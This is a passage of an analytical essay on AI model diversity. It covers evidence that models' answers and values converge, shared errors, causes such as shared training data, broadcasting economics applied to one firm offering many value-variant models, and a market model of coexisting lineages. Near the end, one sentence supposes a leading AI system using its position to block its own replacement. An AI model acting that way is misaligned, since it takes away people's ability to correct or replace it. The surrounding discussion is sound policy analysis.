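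Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they share a topic and usually a length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

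In the original study, 61% of pairs from a single model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after the correction. The correction weakens the evidence of similarity between models more, because the lowest averages, around 0.71, are about what pairs with different ideas would score. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers as diverse as people ordinarily are.

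Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence fails to establish a hivemind, not that models are diverse. That evidence mainly lacks a comparison with humans. For example, the river is a very old metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do.

### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar models' answers are with how similar people's are. It used 390 requests in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers, and collected 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models in five families. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two models and 0.657 for answers from two people. By this measure, asking several models instead of asking one repeatedly adds about half as much variety as asking several people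 would. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect their similarity. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from a single model by cutting every text to 500 characters, and the gap hardly changed. They also found the gap with other embeddings and with a measure that counts shared sequences of letters. But they report the comparison between different models only at full length and in one embedding, so length may explain part of the 0.750.

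These scores are also unsuitable as similarities in the measure D. With them, 23 equally popular models would count as 1.3 effective models, but even 23 different people would count as only 1.5.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", repeated each request eight times and counted exact matches instead of comparing embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same alternative. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The frequency of words in ordinary text does not explain this. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would have had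 a share of about 12% on average instead of 63%.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples about twenty years earlier. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, only 31% of the students listed oak first. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the effective number of answers in 14 categories was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while the models were giving one. In one exception, two-thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models did so only twice in 820 answers.

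These studies all found that models' default answers vary less than people's, and the result is fairly secure because the studies have different weaknesses. The multilingual study uses real requests and human answers but may confuse style with content. The census avoids that problem but covers choices with little at stake, such as oak or maple. A model could give the most conventional answer in all of Parikh's categories and still have unusual views on euthanasia.

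### Errors that models share

If diverse systems are to check one another, shared errors matter more than shared metaphors. The rate at which two models agree does not reveal shared errors on its own, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are independent, the second is wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on 1% of all questions. If they tend to fail on the same questions, the second might be wrong on 70% of the first model's mistakes, and both would be wrong on 7% of all questions. The second model is equally accurate in both cases, but it is much less useful as a check when the errors overlap.

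*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* reports a test of five OpenAI models on 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios in which two values conflict. Three models, one of which was also among the five, judged whether each answer complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. They flagged at least one of the five as breaching or possibly breaching the spec in 23.9% of the scenarios, and all five in 1.1%. These figures imply that if the models had failed independently and equally often, all five would have failed together in about one in two million scenarios.

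Their failures therefore cluster heavily, partly because of the specification itself. The researchers found that some of its principles contradict one another, so perhaps no answer could have complied in those cases. All five models also come from one developer. The figures suggest that a model from the same developer is a poor check, but they don't show how much better a rival's model would be. A similar calculation across developers, on questions with known answers, would help to settle that.

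Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models from six developers to judge 25 quantities that a court might have to assess, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should last or how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the people's but varied less. They also tended to favour the government and corporations, and they most closely matched the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues consider these leanings suggestive and call for further research. There is no correct length for a traffic stop, so such a leaning is not exactly an error, but a user would probably not discover it by consulting a second model.

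### What models value

The most ambitious comparison of values is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then had 23 models choose between pairs of events, presenting each pair in both orders. From the choices they estimated a utility for every event, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the model prefers event x to event y with probability

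Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model chooses the better event 84% of the time. Each model ends up with a list of 500 utilities, and the cosine between two lists shows how similarly the two models rank the world.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the lists became more alike as models scored higher on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. In a separate test on 150 American policy proposals, most models had similar, left-leaning political values. Parikh mentions a later dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, that also shows models ranking the world almost identically.

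Some of the rise in similarity could come from more consistent answers rather than converging values. The weaker models were more often indifferent, and more often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Such noise makes two models' measured preferences look different even if their values are the same. If each model's measured preferences have a correlation of 0.6 with its underlying ones, two models with identical underlying preferences will have measured preferences that correlate at only 0.36. If the first correlation is 0.95, the second rises to 0.90. But noise cannot explain why the most capable models agree so closely, since it would only make them look less alike.

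Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement among five American and five Chinese models. They took 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, about subjects such as work, money and family, and wrote possible actions that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or tradition. Each question asked the models to choose among four of these actions. They calculated how often each model chose each value, and the resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

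Two models whose profiles have a correlation of 0.99 can still give different advice in many dilemmas, because a profile records only how often a model chooses each value. For example, both could choose benevolence 20% of the time but never in the same dilemma. The human profiles are also noisier, because each person answered only about 107 questions. For a value chosen 10% of the time, the share has a standard error of about three percentage points for a person, compared with a fraction of a point for most of the models. But noise is very unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so people do seem to differ much more than models in their overall priorities. The average human profile and the average model profile had a correlation of 0.99, so models appear to have the priorities of an average American without the variation between individuals.

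A model's stated values are a poor guide to what it recommends. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about values. The models' answers correlated with their choices in the dilemmas at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Gemini stood out from the other models in its questionnaire answers but not in its choices. Comparing rival models by questionnaire could therefore find differences that don't appear in use, or miss some that matter.

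### Where developers differ

The stress test of model specifications found much more disagreement than the studies by Mazeika and Huang did. The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had models write requests in which two of these values conflict. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus helped to score, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value.

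Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a large disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement across most of them. The developers' models differed clearly on most values. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. Some values, including social equity, showed no clear pattern by developer. Models from the same developer also disagreed with each other in thousands of scenarios.

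Two developers can publish nearly the same principles and still train models that apply them differently, partly because a written specification leaves many conflicts unresolved. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people and algorithms that rank answers in training then have considerable discretion in resolving them.

The researchers designed these scenarios to force a choice, and many contain a user who pushes for one side, so the proportions are a poor guide to everyday use. The design also helps to reconcile the results with Huang's. An average over thousands of ordinary dilemmas hides disagreements about particular cases, and a choice among four prepared actions hides differences in how far a model goes along with a request or what it adds. Rival models therefore seem to share a broad ranking of values but differ in how they settle hard conflicts. Having several models gives users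 some choice of character, but less protection if the shared ranking is wrong.

Comparisons of moral judgement can also miss some of the lineages that people use. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI by reading the probabilities they assigned to each possible next word. Anthropic does not provide these probabilities, so the test left out Claude. The test also had to switch off reasoning, although many people now use models that reason before they answer.

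### Whether agreement rises with capability

Several findings suggest that better models are more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher exam scores were more similar to one another. Davey and colleagues found that the gap in variety between models and people was wider in languages that a model translates well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models come closer to people's moral and political values, and models that move toward the same values also become more like one another.

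According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models closely follow the average preferences from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare, but exaggerate them, choosing the same option almost every time. If 70% of people would spare one group and 30% the other, two people picked at random would agree 58% of the time, while two models that always side with the majority would agree every time, even though each would fairly reflect what most people think.

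Parikh's results count against a general law that models become more alike over time. He scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given those of all the others. Newer models in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines tended to give more conventional answers than their predecessors. The Claude line did the same until its fifth generation, when several models gave less conventional answers. When Parikh compared only models of a similar size class, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

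DeepSeek's models suggest that developers can make a capable model much less predictable through later training, at least in small matters. Two versions of the company's V3 model share an original base, yet one was fairly conventional and the other, V3.2, was the third most unusual of all 105 models. But much of V3.2's difference came from sampling more widely among possible answers, and the difference shrank when Parikh asked for its single most likely answer.

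### Causes of convergence without a monopoly

Distillation from a rival makes models more alike, but so do several other causes, most obviously shared training text. Patel and colleagues note that many developers probably use the same large collections of web pages, including Common Crawl, a public archive. Much of this text is in English, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* warns that it can tilt models towards the values of rich Western countries even when people use them in other languages.

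Parikh found signs of this cause in open base models. He took the six or so most popular answers in each category and checked which one the base model considered most probable. The base model's top choice was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The preference for oak is therefore largely present before assistant training.

Post-training then makes a model more likely to give the favourite answer. Parikh tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1, whose developers publish every stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 57% after two further stages. Some of the increase came from the model learning to answer a question at all. Similarly, in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did most to set a model's stances.

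Preference training can make models' outputs more similar still if reward models favour one good answer over another. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed about them. A developer that trains on such scores teaches its model to prefer one answer where people would have accepted several. If other developers use similar reward models, their models will probably learn to prefer the same answer.

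Shared benchmarks may also make rival models more alike. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that a place at the top of a public ranking brings a developer press coverage, investment, staff and customers, so all developers work towards the same target. Their argument is based on incentives, not measurements. It applies most directly to skills, because most of the benchmarks they discuss test knowledge or problem-solving. Benchmarks would affect values more if developers also competed on standard tests of, say, political balance or harmful advice.

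Competing for the same customers can have the same effect. Suppose people's tastes are spread evenly from 0, for a very cautious model, to 100, for a very permissive one, and everyone chooses the model closest to their taste. Developers at 30 and 70 each get half the market. If the first moves to 60, it gets everyone below 65, or 65% of the market. Its rival then has the same reason to move towards the middle, and both end up at 50, although many customers would prefer a more cautious or more permissive model. This example assumes equal prices. Developers that compete hard on price have a reason to keep their models different, since customers with a strong preference will pay more for a model that suits them.

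Legal and reputational risks narrow the range of outputs further. Developers that sell in the same countries face much the same liability for dangerous medical advice or help with a crime, and their large business customers worry about the same scandals. These risks should affect refusals and answers on sensitive subjects far more than choices of metaphor. They cannot explain why models name oak when asked for a tree, because that answer carries no legal risk.

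### Telling the causes apart

A match between two models' answers is stronger evidence of copying when the answer is rare. If 95% of models name oak, a match on oak raises the odds of copying relative to coincidence by a factor of only about 1.05, even if a copy would always reproduce the answer. For an answer that only 1% of models give, the factor is 100. Parikh therefore left out matches on a category's most common answer, such as oak, and weighted the others by −log₂ of their frequency. The weight is 3.3 for an answer with 10% of the total and 6.6 for one with 1%.

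By this measure, models from the same family share more rare answers than their general habits would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with an expected 43. But Parikh could not identify any individual pair among the 5,460 as related. To identify a particular copy, researchers would need many more requests and would have to rule out other sources of the shared answers, such as a dataset that both developers bought.

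Open training records allow a more direct test. OLMo's base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, while the fine-tuned version did so 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In one part of the data, however, a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" more often than any other. This is a plausible source, but proving it would require removing those examples and training the model again.

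Timing also helps separate copying from the effects of shared training text. A model cannot copy one that did not exist yet, so a preference in models from before chatbots became common must have another cause. The two causes are harder to separate in recent models, because the web pages they train on include a great deal of writing by other models.

Models may also agree because they are right. Two models can agree that 17 is prime without copying or shared data. Researchers can rule out this explanation by using requests that have no correct answer, as Parikh did, or by looking only at mistakes. Two models that give the same unusual wrong answer probably got it from a common source.

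Neither method works well for values, because there is no agreed list of right answers. American and Chinese models may have agreed on Huang and colleagues' dilemmas because both groups learned something true, or at least something most people accept. They could equally have agreed because both learned from the same English-language web pages, or because the Chinese developers trained on American outputs. A better test would compare models trained on text from separate cultures, with all chatbot writing removed. If those models still agreed, that would be some evidence that their values are sound, or at least widely shared. If the agreement depended on shared text, ten models that agreed would be little better evidence than one.

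## Whether one company could offer many value systems

More companies in a market do not guarantee more kinds of model, because rival developers have reasons to make similar ones. One company can also have good reasons to offer several kinds. Economists studying broadcasting showed that a monopolist sometimes offers more variety than competitors would. That is encouraging for diversity of values in a concentrated market, but one owner would control every variant.

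### When one owner offers more variety than rivals

The earlier example, in which two developers both moved to the middle of a scale from very cautious to very permissive, follows a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Each developer moved to take customers from the other. A company that owned both AI models would have no reason to do this, because it would only be taking customers from itself.

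Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, apply the idea to radio. They place listeners' tastes on a scale from 0 to 100 and assume that people listen less the further their taste is from the nearest station. In one version of the model, two rival stations both choose 50 and together attract 75% of the possible listening. If they merge, the owner moves them to 25 and 75, which raises listening to 87.5% and each station's profit by more than 80%.

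A merger can also reduce variety. In another version, listeners lose interest four times as quickly with distance, and running a station costs as much as 20% of the possible listening brings in. Three independent stations can survive, at 20, 50 and 80. Someone who owned all three would close one and put the others at 25 and 75, because a third station would add only about 17% of the possible listening, which wouldn't cover its cost. An independent middle station survives partly by taking listeners from the other two.

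Peter Steiner's 1952 model uses separate types of programme instead of a scale. Suppose that 80% of the audience want type A, 15% want B and 5% want C. Each person listens only to their favourite type, and stations of the same type share its audience equally. Three rival stations would all offer A, since a third of 80% is about 27%, more than the 15% available from B. A fourth and fifth would also choose A. A sixth would get only 13% from A, so it would offer B. People who want C would have to wait for about the eighteenth station, which would get 5% whichever type it chose.

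A monopolist with three channels cares about their total audience. Three channels of type A would attract 80% of people, while one channel of each type would attract everyone. The monopolist therefore offers all three types as long as 5% of the audience covers the cost of a channel.

This result depends on people refusing their second choice. If those who prefer B or C would listen to A when nothing better was on, the monopolist could reach everyone with one channel of A and save the cost of the other two. It could also choose a compromise that was nobody's favourite, if everyone would accept it. Competition would then eventually produce more variety than monopoly. Six rival stations would all offer A, but a seventh would get 14% of the audience by offering A and 15% by offering B, so it would choose B.

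### What happened when radio stations merged

Until 1996, American law let a company own at most three or four radio stations in one local market. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the limit to between five stations in the smallest markets and eight in the largest. A wave of mergers followed, and the average HHI across 243 markets rose from 1,272 in 1993 to 2,096 in 1997. Because the law allowed more consolidation in large markets than in small ones, Berry and Waldfogel could separate the effect of mergers from national trends by comparing the two groups.

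Markets with fewer than 15 stations kept about the same number of owners and gained an average of 3.9 stations and 2.7 formats (types of programming, such as country or classical). Markets with 30 or more stations lost an average of nine owners and gained only 1.2 stations, but they gained 4.2 formats. In Berry and Waldfogel's main estimate, each owner lost added about 0.15 formats to a market and reduced its growth in stations by about 0.32. The average market lost 3.7 owners, which would account for about half an extra format.

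The rise in formats per station held up in Berry and Waldfogel's checks, but the rise in the total number of formats is less certain. The estimated effect on total formats disappeared when they used earlier data from 158 of the markets to account for existing trends. In a simpler comparison of the same data, the number of formats grew more slowly in markets that had lost more owners. The safest conclusion is that mergers slowed the growth in stations without reducing variety. *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets*, a later analysis of the industry, mentions 2009 work by Sweeting that also found more variety after the mergers.

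Counting formats, like counting companies, doesn't measure how similar they are. Fourteen of the thirty most played songs on rock stations were also in the top thirty on alternative stations, while the country list had no songs in common with any other format's. Some of the new formats were hybrids of existing ones. A format also reveals little about a station's outlook, since one owner can broadcast the same opinions on a rock station and a country station.

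Berry and Waldfogel also found that owners placed their stations close together. Two stations with the same owner in the same market had similar but not identical formats 27.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for unrelated stations. For stations with the same owner in different markets, which don't compete for listeners, the figure was 22.0%. The extra similarity within a market suggests that owners were filling gaps that a newcomer could have used. In a third version of the model, with slightly cheaper stations, an owner at 25 and 75 moves to 29 and 71, because a newcomer at 50 would then lose money. An AI developer with a wide range of variants could likewise leave no room for a small independent developer, so there could be more variety but fewer independent lineages.

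The usual economic calculations also leave out some of the benefits of variety. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, estimate that a planner who considered only stations and advertisers would close 50% to 60% of the stations in most formats. *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* distinguishes people's enjoyment of programmes from the political value of citizens encountering a variety of views. Some people argue that even the variety that maximises enjoyment is too little for this political purpose. Diversity of AI values has a similar uncounted benefit as a hedge.

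### A thousand constitutions

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that every frontier developer train many kinds of AI on many constitutions that reflect different values, instead of training all its models on one. It argues that this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, unlock "emergent value" and avoid value lock-in, a state in which society can no longer revise its AI systems' values.

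The argument about risk is that diversity serves as a hedge. Lehrer (2025) argues in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* that if all AI systems share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them.

An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the argument about legitimacy. Anthropic invited members of the public to propose and vote on principles for an AI. The resulting constitution shared only about half its concepts and values with the one Anthropic had written. The participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept only the statements with enough support in both. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the groups strongly disagreed about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and whether it should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. A single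 constitution must either omit such questions or side with one group. Two constitutions could give each group an AI that it considers legitimate, although each might still object to the other's.

"Emergent value" is the least definite of the four benefits. One possibility is that AI systems with different outlooks would learn from disagreement. Lehrer expects systems to develop better moral judgement if users, institutions and rival systems expose them to conflicting but reasonable values, but he offers no experimental evidence.

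A range of constitutions would protect against value lock-in by keeping alternatives in use, so people who changed their minds could switch to another. This works only as long as the alternatives remain available.

### Separate ethics for separate professions

AI systems' values could also differ by profession. Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, a Washington research organisation, notes that human professions already have different codes. Medical ethics require a doctor to admit an error, while a lawyer advising the same doctor may have to recommend silence. Lehrer wants AI systems that perform surgery, conduct litigation or design bridges to follow the code of the relevant profession and be certified, which private bodies could often do. General-purpose systems would develop more varied temperaments within the law.

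His existing examples are religious. Magisterium AI answers from Catholic teaching and does not speculate beyond it. Rebbe.io answers from rabbinic sources and discusses dietary law in detail, but it doesn't recommend kosher restaurants, because a recommendation would confuse a religious ruling with a preference.

Professional codes are a sensible way to fit an AI's conduct to its job, but they do little to protect against wrong values. The same society can approve of both the doctor's candour and the lawyer's caution, because each serves a purpose in a system the society accepts. The religious assistants come closer to providing that protection, since Catholics and Jews disagree about some of what is right. But a specialised assistant can run on another company's general model, and it then shares that model's faults.

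### Whether a company would want to offer them

Many people prefer values that no leading model puts first. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 American adults and 23 models the same ten scenarios, each setting two values against each other. In one, a user with little money and no new job wants to resign after a bad day. The AI can write the resignation letter at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the consequences, which Mitic and colleagues count as helpfulness. They treated the value that won most of a respondent's consistent choices as the one that respondent put first.

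| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

So about 37% of the people put a value first that none of the models put first. The sample was American and there were few scenarios, so the exact shares matter less than the mismatch. Steiner's model can explain why rivals duplicate one another, but not why seven AI models would serve the smallest group and none would serve the 19% of people who put autonomy first.

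Mitic and colleagues suggest the explanation is that each variant adds the cost of its own safety tests, regulatory documents and monitoring, however few people use it, and that a middle position is easiest for a developer to defend against critics on every side. They did not test this explanation, but both reasons would also apply to a monopolist.

Most people who can't get a model with their preferred values presumably use current models anyway, just as radio listeners might accept their second choice of program. That weakens a monopolist's reason to offer variety. But unlike free radio stations, AI companies can charge for a closer match. If a company has 100 million paying customers, and 5% of them would pay an extra $2 a month for a variant with their preferred values, the variant would bring in $10 million a month. With a million customers, it would bring in $100,000, which might not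 cover its safety tests. A very large company can therefore afford to serve minorities that a small one cannot.

Mitic and colleagues calculate that adding three new types of model to the existing 23 would reduce the average mismatch by up to 81%. But each new type puts all its weight on one value, and the calculation favours such extremes. It scores a model by multiplying each of the user's weights by the model's weight on the same value and adding the results. If a user gives safety a weight of 0.4, and honesty and autonomy 0.3 each, a model with all its weight on safety would score 0.4, while a model with exactly the user's weights would score only 0.34. When Mitic and colleagues instead scored models by how closely they matched the user, the best small set consisted of three mixed types.

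### Whether variants would differ in values or only in manner

A company could sell ten variants that sound different and give much the same advice. The best evidence that training can change more than how a model sounds comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They trained copies of one small open model, Mistral-7B, each on one of four constitutions. These were a consequentialist constitution, based on the results of actions; a deontological one, based on duties that hold whatever the results; a virtue constitution, which stressed character; and one that made the AI subordinate to human authority. Each copy learned from 1,000 examples. For half of them, another model had revised answers to harmful requests so that the answers fit the constitution.

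Del Pinal and colleagues then asked the models whether they would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. The consequentialist version agreed with consequentialist statements more than the other versions, and the deontological version agreed with them least. The virtue version also matched its constitution, though the original model already leaned that way. The subordinate version's results were less clear, mainly because it hedged so much. Most of these differences appeared even when the harmful requests in the training examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

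This is some evidence against *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues that training on a constitution teaches a model which answers count as compliant but not what the principles mean. Models that had learned only how to refuse harassment would not obviously know which ethical theory to endorse. But the models were only endorsing statements, and Huang and colleagues found that a model's answers to a questionnaire about values are a poor guide to the advice it gives. A more convincing test would give the variants long tasks in which their constitutions required different actions, and check whether users could tell the variants apart by what they did.

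### Shared flaws

Even variants with different values may fail together if they share a base model. Let b be the chance that the base has a serious flaw that later training doesn't remove, and m the chance that any one constitution is badly mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all k variants are bad is

b + (1 − b) × mᵏ.

With b at 5% and m at 20%, a single model is bad 24% of the time. Ten variants on one base would all be bad about 5% of the time, and a thousand would do no better, because they would all share that base. Five variants on each of two unrelated bases would all be bad only about 0.25% of the time. Using several constitutions therefore protects well against a mistake in one of them, which is the proposal's main purpose, but adding a second base helps more than adding another 990 variants. Treating the mistakes as independent is also optimistic if the same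 staff write every constitution and the same model grades every variant.

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a harsher objection. It argues that a thousand AIs are no help if developers cannot make any of them care about good things. On this view, the danger is that training methods produce aims nobody wanted, and changing the constitution doesn't change the methods. The objection is right if the methods always fail. If they fail only sometimes, having several variants raises the chance that at least one turns out well, but people would still have to recognise it, and it would have to be strong enough to matter among the others.

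### One owner and a permitted range

A company can retrain or withdraw all its variants with one decision. It might do so to save money, after a scandal, or because a new owner has different views. Running a variant on the customer's own computer doesn't necessarily prevent this. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that an agent on a personal machine still answers first to its maker if the maker can revise its permissions.

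Governments could also put pressure on all of one company's variants at once. Lawfare describes how the American federal government has tried to influence the values of AI models through executive orders, procurement rules and the actions of two agencies. If one company supplied all the variants, an official who wanted to remove one set of values from the market would have to persuade or compel only that company. With several developers, some might refuse, and those in other countries could be out of reach.

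A developer also decides which values to offer. Some limits are desirable, since nobody should sell a variant that helps terrorists. But a developer is unlikely to train a model to argue that customers should use less AI, or that the company should break itself up, even if those views turn out to be right. If there are only a few variants, someone also has to decide whose preferences to neglect. In Mitic and colleagues' calculations, the three single-value types that do best on average favour safety, honesty and autonomy. Offering only these three instead of the current 23 models would cut the average mismatch from 0.140 to 0.032, but raise it from 0.175 to 0.215 for people who put equity first.

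People outside the company could choose the range of value systems instead. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a nationally representative council of 100 people, who would serve for two years after three months of preparation. They would select three constitutions from a pool instead of writing their own. This would reduce the developer's control over the range, though whoever assembled the pool and the training material would keep some influence. *Living constitutions* (2026) asks who should write a constitution and what would make it legitimate, and selecting from a pool only partly answers these questions.

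The strongest practical reply to these objections is that ten variants from one company are still better than one. They guard against a mistaken constitution, cost far less than ten base models and give customers practice in choosing. If the company has rivals, it also risks losing customers when it withdraws a variant they like. A monopolist faces little such risk, so the reply is weakest where people would depend most on one company's variants.

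### What independence would require

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on checks and balances, describes political constitutions as attempts to deter the abuse of power, above all by dividing power. An AI constitution does not divide power if its developer can rewrite it alone. For a variant to be independent, someone outside the developer would first need control over changes to its values. For instance, a separate body might have to approve any new constitution, and it would need access to the model to check that training had followed the text.

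A variant would also need a way to stay in use if the company dropped it. If the company had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them could keep running the model. A trustee with a copy of the weights and a licence to operate the model could do the same. Either way, somebody would have to pay for computers, and without further training the model would soon fall behind newer ones.

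Protecting against shared flaws requires more separation. Lehrer would give systems with high-stakes duties separate training environments, oversight bodies and technical stacks (the layers of software and hardware they run on). To guard against a flaw in a shared base model, a variant would need a separate base model with its own training data and, ideally, its own reward models and graders. That costs far more than post-training another variant.

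## Conditions under which several lineages could survive

A second base model with its own data and graders is expensive, so several lineages will survive only if somebody has a lasting reason to pay for each of them. Many people expect competition to provide that reason. The technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a "singleton", one extremely powerful AI built by whoever got there first, with a plural world in which almost everyone has access to many models. He thinks the plural world is better, because some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrating power in one person, government or group.

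### Whether competition undermines diversity

Free competition may not preserve the diversity of AI lineages. If returns increase with size, every customer who picks the better or cheaper model makes it a little harder for the others to survive, and one lineage can win even if nobody cheats or seizes power. In that case, it would be a mistake to defend free competition as a way to protect diversity, because competition would destroy it. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites Tim Wu's account of information industries such as radio, which began with a burst of innovation and ended up controlled by monopolies.

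Defenders of competition can reply that no winner stays dominant for long. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying railway track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. Four years after the first line opened, a rival could have built the same line for 1/64 of the original cost. New technology has also undone real monopolies, as when lorries took freight from the railways. The comparison is weaker at the AI frontier, where the leader keeps building more capable models and a follower's costs rise with the leader's. An open market also guarantees less diversity than a hedge needs, because it leaves room for a challenger but doesn't bring back the lineage that lost, and the challenger may have been trained on the leader's outputs.

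Another reply is that governments often create lasting dominance. Patents, for example, are monopolies that governments grant. Some antitrust scholars want to regulate AI companies like utilities, and a government that did so might let one company dominate while controlling its prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook's warning that such regulation often remains after the natural monopoly has ended. This is a good argument against some remedies, but it does not answer the objection, because a market can also lock in to one technology without any government, as it does in Arthur's model.

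A market with one leader at a time might still provide variety if the leader keeps changing. Within a few years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model. If successive leaders have different values, people will live with several value systems over a decade, though only one at a time.

Succession is a poor substitute for coexistence as a guard against wrong values. Suppose each leader has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Over ten successive leaders, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 40%, and everyone depends on a flawed leader while it leads. Ten coexisting lineages are just as likely to include a flawed one, but if they are equally popular, it reaches only a tenth of users, who have nine others to compare it with. Succession works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but it fails if a leader uses its position to prevent the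 next change of leader. Coexistence doesn't help if one flawed system can do irreversible harm by itself.

### A simple model of coexistence

A small model shows what coexistence requires. Let xᵢ be the market share of lineage i, and let its use grow at the rate

bᵢ − c xᵢ.

Here bᵢ is how fast the lineage would grow if it had hardly any users, which depends on its quality and price, and c is how much its growth slows as its own share rises. With two lineages, the shares stop changing when both grow equally fast. Since the shares add up to 1, this happens at

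x₁ = 1/2 + (b₁ − b₂)/(2c).

If c is 0.2 and the leader's b is 0.05 higher than its rival's, the leader settles at 62.5% of the market and the rival keeps 37.5%. If the difference in b is 0.3, the formula gives the leader 125%, which means it takes the whole market. A rival with almost no users grows at b₂, while a leader with the whole market grows at b₁ − c, so the rival can recover only if the difference in b is smaller than c.

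Elimination can be slow. If the rates are per year, a rival facing a gap of 0.3 eventually loses about 10% of its remaining share each year, so its share takes about seven years to halve. The lead in AI has usually changed hands within months, so the gap could reverse many times in that period.

But a developer can run out of money long before its share reaches zero. If five lineages have b equal to 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and c is again 0.2, three of them survive, with about 58%, 33% and 8% of the market. If a developer needs 10% of the market to pay for its next model, the third fails as well, and the other two move to 62.5% and 37.5%. Doubling c to 0.4 would keep three lineages above 10%.

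Increasing returns make c negative, because a lineage then grows faster as its share rises. With c at −0.2 and a gap of 0.05, the two lineages grow at the same rate when the better one has 37.5% of the market. This balance is unstable. If the better lineage's share is slightly higher, it eventually takes the whole market, and if its share is slightly lower, the worse lineage does, which is Arthur's lock-in expressed in market shares.

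A real market has both stabilising and destabilising forces, and c is their sum. If stabilising forces contribute 0.3 and increasing returns subtract 0.1, c is 0.2 and two similar lineages can coexist. If network effects among agents increased the amount subtracted to 0.4, c would be −0.1 and the two lineages could not coexist.

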